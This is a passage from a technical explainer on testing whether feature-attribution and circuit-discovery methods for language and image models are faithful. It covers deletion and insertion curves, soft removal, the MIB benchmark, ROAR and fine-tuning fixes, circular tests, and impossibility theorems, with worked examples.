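The required accuracy can change which method is best. On the name task with Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found that plain attribution patching had a relative error below 2% and took 0.27 seconds per layer. To get below 1%, patching the neurons with the largest estimates took 2,416 exact patches and 16.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. But on a subject-verb agreement task, 32 exact patches were enough to get below 1% in 0.43 seconds, faster than Guided-AP's 1.25 seconds. With its fixed budget of 256 exact patches, Guided-AP did not get below 0.5% on either task.

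## Testing faithfulness when the exact score is unaffordable

On a long document or a very large model, even a small sample of exact Shapley values can take too much computation, so there may be no exact scores to compare the approximate ones with. Researchers can still test the approximate scores by removing or keeping the highest-scoring parts of the input, rerunning the model and measuring how its output changes. This takes a few dozen runs per input. The test measures faithfulness to one kind of change in the input, not approximation error.

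Looking at attribution scores can't replace testing whether they are faithful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a 2018 finding that some attribution methods gave similar explanations for a trained image model and for one with random weights.

### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To make a deletion curve, the researcher starts from the full input, removes its parts in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the parts in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion, so the area under the deletion curve is small and the area under the insertion curve is large. For images, *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps and replaces removed pixels with the dataset's average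 colour.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 after reading four sentences. Removing them in ranked order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging neighbouring points gives a deletion area of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.275$$

Adding the sentences to an empty text in the same order raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives an insertion area of 0.725. Some researchers report only the difference between the two areas, which is 0.45 here.

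Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Sarpong and Commey credit to DeYoung and colleagues, use a fixed number of parts. If $R_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring parts, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(N) - v(R_k)$$

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model's prediction depends on the selected parts, and sufficiency near zero, meaning those parts alone are enough to produce it. For the top sentence in the example, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.2.

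The choice of $k$ can change the conclusion. In the earlier example with two redundant clues, removing one clue lowers the probability by only 0.118, so the comprehensiveness for $k=1$ suggests that the top clue hardly matters. For $k=2$, the comprehensiveness is 0.952. Curves avoid the choice by covering every value of $k$.

### Soft removal

These tests use only the order of the scores. Soft versions also use their sizes, by keeping or removing each token at random with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan examine a pair of such tests from 2024. With scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$ and sets its embedding to zero otherwise. The comprehensiveness test removes it with probability $s_i$. Both measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token move, using the Hellinger distance:

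$$H(p,p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_w \bigl(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p'_w}\bigr)^2}$$

This is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With $H_0$ for the distance after zeroing every token, the two measures are

$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\,H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

If zeroing everything moves the distribution by 0.8, and keeping tokens according to their scores leaves a distance of 0.2, the soft sufficiency is 0.75. Higher is better on both measures.

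Huang and Chan found that methods do better on these measures when they give high scores to everything. On film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132. Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing each token's representation, kept 8 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.032. The random scores did better largely because they left more text in the model's input.

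To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If the target is 0.6, $\alpha = 0.5$ raises them to 0.9 and 0.3. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5.

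### Keeping only part of the model

The same idea works for components inside a model. A researcher keeps a selected circuit, disables everything else and measures how much of the behaviour remains. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard version of this test, with four models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks that include the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

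Outside the circuit, each component takes the value it would have on a second prompt, usually one with a different right answer. Let $m$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.5 for the circuit, then $f$ is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

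Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. The two metrics can disagree when some components make the right answer less likely. Leaving those components out of the circuit might raise $f$ to 1.25, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CPR is therefore suited to finding the components that support a behaviour, while CMD is suited to explaining the model's whole behaviour, including its mistakes.

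The table gives the CMD for the name task on two models. The last column shows how well each method's scores separate a known circuit's connections from the rest, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A value of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Method | GPT-2 Small (CMD) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (CMD) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
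| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching towards average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Exact patching did best on GPT-2 but badly elsewhere, although the other methods are supposed to approximate it. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it takes so long. A deeper problem, they say, is that exact patching measures each connection separately, while the test disables many at once. Exact patching took too long to run on the larger models, so the test on the model was the only way to tell which approximation worked.

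In 2025 three teams entered new methods in a competition based on this benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging four sets of scores gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task, compared with 2.30 for exact patching. Another team's method discarded connections whose scores changed sign between random samples of the prompts. Its CMD on Qwen's name task was 0.01, as good as any method's, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.13 and 0.14 for the two integrated-gradient versions. A method's rank on one task is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on another.

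### The objection from unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to all removal tests runs as follows:

1. A removal test treats a fall in the output as evidence that the removed parts mattered.
2. Removing parts creates inputs unlike any the model saw in training.
3. On an unfamiliar input, a model's output can change for reasons that have nothing to do with lost evidence.
4. A fall in the output is therefore not enough to show that the removed parts mattered.

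*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence for the third premise. It tested 11 ways of replacing pixels on an image classifier. With most of them, the classifier still confidently named an object when the replacement filled the whole image. The soft tests on language models show something similar. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one of the models that Huang and Chan tested had a soft comprehensiveness of 1.89 for random scores, which means that zeroing some of the words moved its predictions about twice as far as zeroing all of them.

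The objection applies more to insertion than to deletion, because insertion starts from an empty input. Picard and colleagues found that 80% of insertion's score came from images very unlike the training data, while 80% of deletion's score came from fairly ordinary ones. However, insertion ranked attribution methods more consistently across the 11 replacements, which they suggest is because it gives high scores to any method that quickly makes the image recognisable again. They also found a trade-off, because replacements that removed more information produced stranger images.

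A partial defence is to compare each method with random removal of the same number of parts, since random removal also produces unnatural inputs. In Huang and Chan's deletion tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a random order scored 0.231 and the best method 0.286, so about four fifths of the best score required no knowledge of which words mattered. The remaining difference may not be due only to lost evidence. If one method removes whole sentences and leaves fluent text, while another removes scattered words and leaves fragments, the second could cause a larger fall just because fragments are harder to read.

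The objection also applies to circuit tests, but less strongly. Each value used in activation patching is one that the model produces on some input, but the combination of values from two prompts may never occur in ordinary use.

### Retraining or fine-tuning the model

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", for image models in 2019. The researcher removes the top-ranked parts from the training examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on examples with these gaps, any fall in accuracy is probably due to the missing information.

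The exact score requires explaining every training example and training a new model for each attribution method being compared. Guide Labs trained the 8-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Explaining that much text and retraining on it to compare eight methods is not feasible.

ROAR also has problems that more computation would not solve. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out that the pattern of gaps can reveal the correct label. If a method removes more words from negative reviews than from positive ones, the new model can learn to classify reviews by counting gaps. The new model can also learn to use evidence that the old one ignored. Suppose the old model relies on "wonderful", and a correct explanation leads ROAR to remove that word. If the same reviews usually say "five stars", the new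 model will learn from that phrase and stay accurate, so the correct explanation will fail the test.

Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune a single copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, which takes much less computation and does not depend on any explanation. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked parts, never more than the fine-tuning did. Suppose fine-tuning removed up to 10% of the tokens, which is 20 tokens for an input of 200. If a method marks 50 tokens as important and the researcher wants to remove half of them, the test removes 20 instead of 25.

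To check the test, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to explanations from established methods, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The table shows the results of removing the top-ranked parts. A correlation of −1 means the test put the explanations in the right order, and 1 means it exactly reversed them.

| Test | Small images, Grad-CAM explanations | Film reviews |
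|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −1.00 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | not run |
| Fine-tuning and limited removal | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On the images, plain removal and ROAR gave higher scores to noisier explanations, possibly because Grad-CAM marks compact regions, and removing scattered noise damages an image more than removing one region. Tests that kept the top-ranked parts ordered the explanations correctly in all three cases. On film reviews, plain removal already ordered them correctly, so the evidence that text needs this correction is weak. The text model was also a small network of an older type.

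Fine-tuning creates a different model, so results for the fine-tuned copy apply to the original only if both rely on the same parts of the input. Using a proxy model requires the same assumption. A user without access to the weights may be unable to make a fine-tuned copy.

### Models trained on masked text

Another option is to train the model on masked text from the start, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B, the main model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text in which random tokens have been masked. The share of masked tokens ranges from none to all during training, so masks are ordinary inputs for this model. Its average benchmark results are within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

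Training on masks is meant to meet the condition in Guide Labs' definition of faithfulness that interventions resemble the model's training. The definition's other condition concerns prediction. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the measured change in the output's logit and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ the change that the scores predict. Every intervention in a stated family must satisfy

$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

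for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.

How demanding the definition is depends on the family of interventions. Steerling-8B's input scores are measured by removing one token at a time, so they necessarily match the effect of removing any single token, but they may not predict the effect of removing two. In the two-clue example, the scores add up to a predicted fall in probability of 0.236, but the actual fall is 0.952. The scores therefore pass a test on single removals but fail one that includes pairs, unless the tolerance is at least 0.716.

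Training on random masks also leaves some kinds of mask rare in training. Suppose an answer depends on ten words, and the masking rate in training is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One in 11 random masks then hides all ten words, but those masks also hide about 92% of the other words on average. A deletion test that removes only the ten important words from a long text therefore uses a mask that is still rare in training.

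This solution does not help with an existing model unless someone fine-tunes it on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues did this before Guide Labs extended the idea to pretraining.

### Tests that favour similar methods

A removal test favours methods that work by removal, even with familiar inputs. Huang and Chan compared several types of method, including their own, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with the match between queries and keys in attention. The table shows results for ordinary deletion and insertion on three classification datasets with Llama 3.1 8B, and for the corrected soft tests on five datasets with the 70-billion-parameter version. For deletion and insertion, they measured how often the model's answer changed, so higher scores are better for deletion and lower scores are better for insertion.

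| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | **0.286** | 0.150 | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | **0.142** | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | **0.420** | 0.593 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.416 | **0.619** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.366 | 0.601 |
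| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.377 | 0.510 |

A different method wins each of the four tests. On soft comprehensiveness, random scores beat DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. The change of model between the second and third columns may explain some of the disagreement, but deletion and insertion have different winners even on the same model and data.

Value Zeroing's success on deletion tests is the clearest case of circularity. Huang and Chan say that if the tests measured changes in probability, this method should in theory be the best possible, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing each token. Strictly, that holds only for the first token removed, since the effect of removing each later token depends on which ones are already gone. Even so, the method largely runs the test in advance, which takes about 45 seconds per review, compared with 0.3 seconds for Grad-ELLM.

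Grad-ELLM's high soft comprehensiveness partly reflects tuning, because Huang and Chan chose how many layers it combines, from 1 to 32, by comparing results on the soft tests for each model and dataset. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further with a method that searches directly for the ranking with the best areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A good result on those curves then shows that the search worked, but it is not independent evidence that the explanation is faithful.

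The way a test removes parts can also determine which attribution method scores best. Picard and colleagues prove this for linear models, which are simple enough to have a known best ranking. For example, suppose a model computes $-3x_1 - x_2$ and the input is $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -5$, so the output is 8. Replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 3 for $x_1$ and by 5 for $x_2$. The best deletion ranking therefore puts $x_2$ first, as gradient times input, integrated gradients and single removals do. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the output falls by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The best ranking now puts $x_1$ first, as the plain gradient does. All of these methods describe the model correctly, so the difference in their scores comes from how the test changes the input.

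Similarly, in the *MIB* results, attribution patching did far better on GPT-2 when it estimated the effect of switching to the second prompt's values than when it used average values (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the test also uses the second prompt's values. On the model with a known circuit, where the scoring doesn't depend on the method of disabling components, average values did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better).

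Some faithfulness tests are circular. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values pass it by definition, whether or not the individual scores are useful.

A comparison is more convincing when the test differs from the method. A good result in a deletion test is better evidence for gradient scores, which involve no removal, than for Value Zeroing. But when the user wants to know what happens after a certain kind of removal, a method that measures that effect is the right choice, and its advantage in a test using the same removal is fair.

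### Exact scores that miss the direction of an effect

An exact score can also fail a faithfulness test on the model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a linear classifier to recognise positive film reviews from the internal features of GPT-2 Small. They computed exact SHAP scores for the classifier, so the scores had no approximation error. Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing each of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful" (the first minus the second) changed.

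The sizes of the SHAP scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the sizes of the steering effects. Their signs did not predict whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, with a correlation of −0.05 that was not statistically significant. The classifier's raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects and a non-significant 0.10 with their size.

The formula for the scores helps explain the failure on direction. For a linear classifier, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ is

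$$\bar\phi_j = w_j(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight, $\bar x_j$ is its average activity in the 2,000 sentences that the researchers explained, and $\mu_j$ is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the two averages should be nearly equal, and the sign of their difference is largely chance. A feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.52 gets a score of −0.04, even though turning it up makes the classifier more positive. The score correctly compares the two sets of sentences, but steering asks a different question.

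Averaging is part of the problem. Among features active in a sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the effect of switching the feature off, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. A second mismatch is that the scores explain the classifier, while the test measures GPT-2's output, and the classifier and GPT-2 may use a feature differently. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task.

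When a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, the size rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a single-gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but none of the three methods predicted the direction of steering effects. Checking whether the methods agreed would not have revealed this failure.

### What the impossibility results leave standing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this kind of failure is not limited to particular experiments. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. And if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

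Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an applicant wants to know whether slightly raising one feature, currently at 2 with a baseline of 0, would help. In model A, the output equals the feature's value. In model B, the output rises from 0 to 3 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily to 2 at the applicant's value. The feature's attribution score is 2 − 0 = 2 in both models. But a small increase would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether to expect a benefit.

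The theorem generalises this example. For almost any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. No rule for telling two such behaviours apart from the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. If a rule detects the first behaviour with probability at least $p$ in every model that has it, it also falsely reports that behaviour with probability at least $p$ in some model that has the second.

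The proof assumes a class of models flexible enough to bend between the input and the baseline, which includes ordinary neural networks. It also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network might behave better. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks on eight real datasets of tables and images, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at finding out whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

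Attribution is still useful in several cases. On linear models, these methods identify how the output depends on each feature. For sufficiently small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The theorem also concerns features that can take many values, such as income or pixel brightness, so it doesn't directly cover the removal of a word, which is either present or absent. A leave-one-out effect measures exactly how removing one word changes the output, but a Shapley value may not, as the zero score for "good" in "not good film" showed.

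Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the model on inputs that answer it. This can take much less computation than a full set of scores. For example, checking whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant takes two runs. If ten sentences in a document are suspected of affecting the output, removing each one alone and every pair together takes 56 runs, including one on the full text. An approximate method can choose the ten sentences, and the runs then measure the effect of removing them, but they can't detect an important sentence that the approximate method left out.
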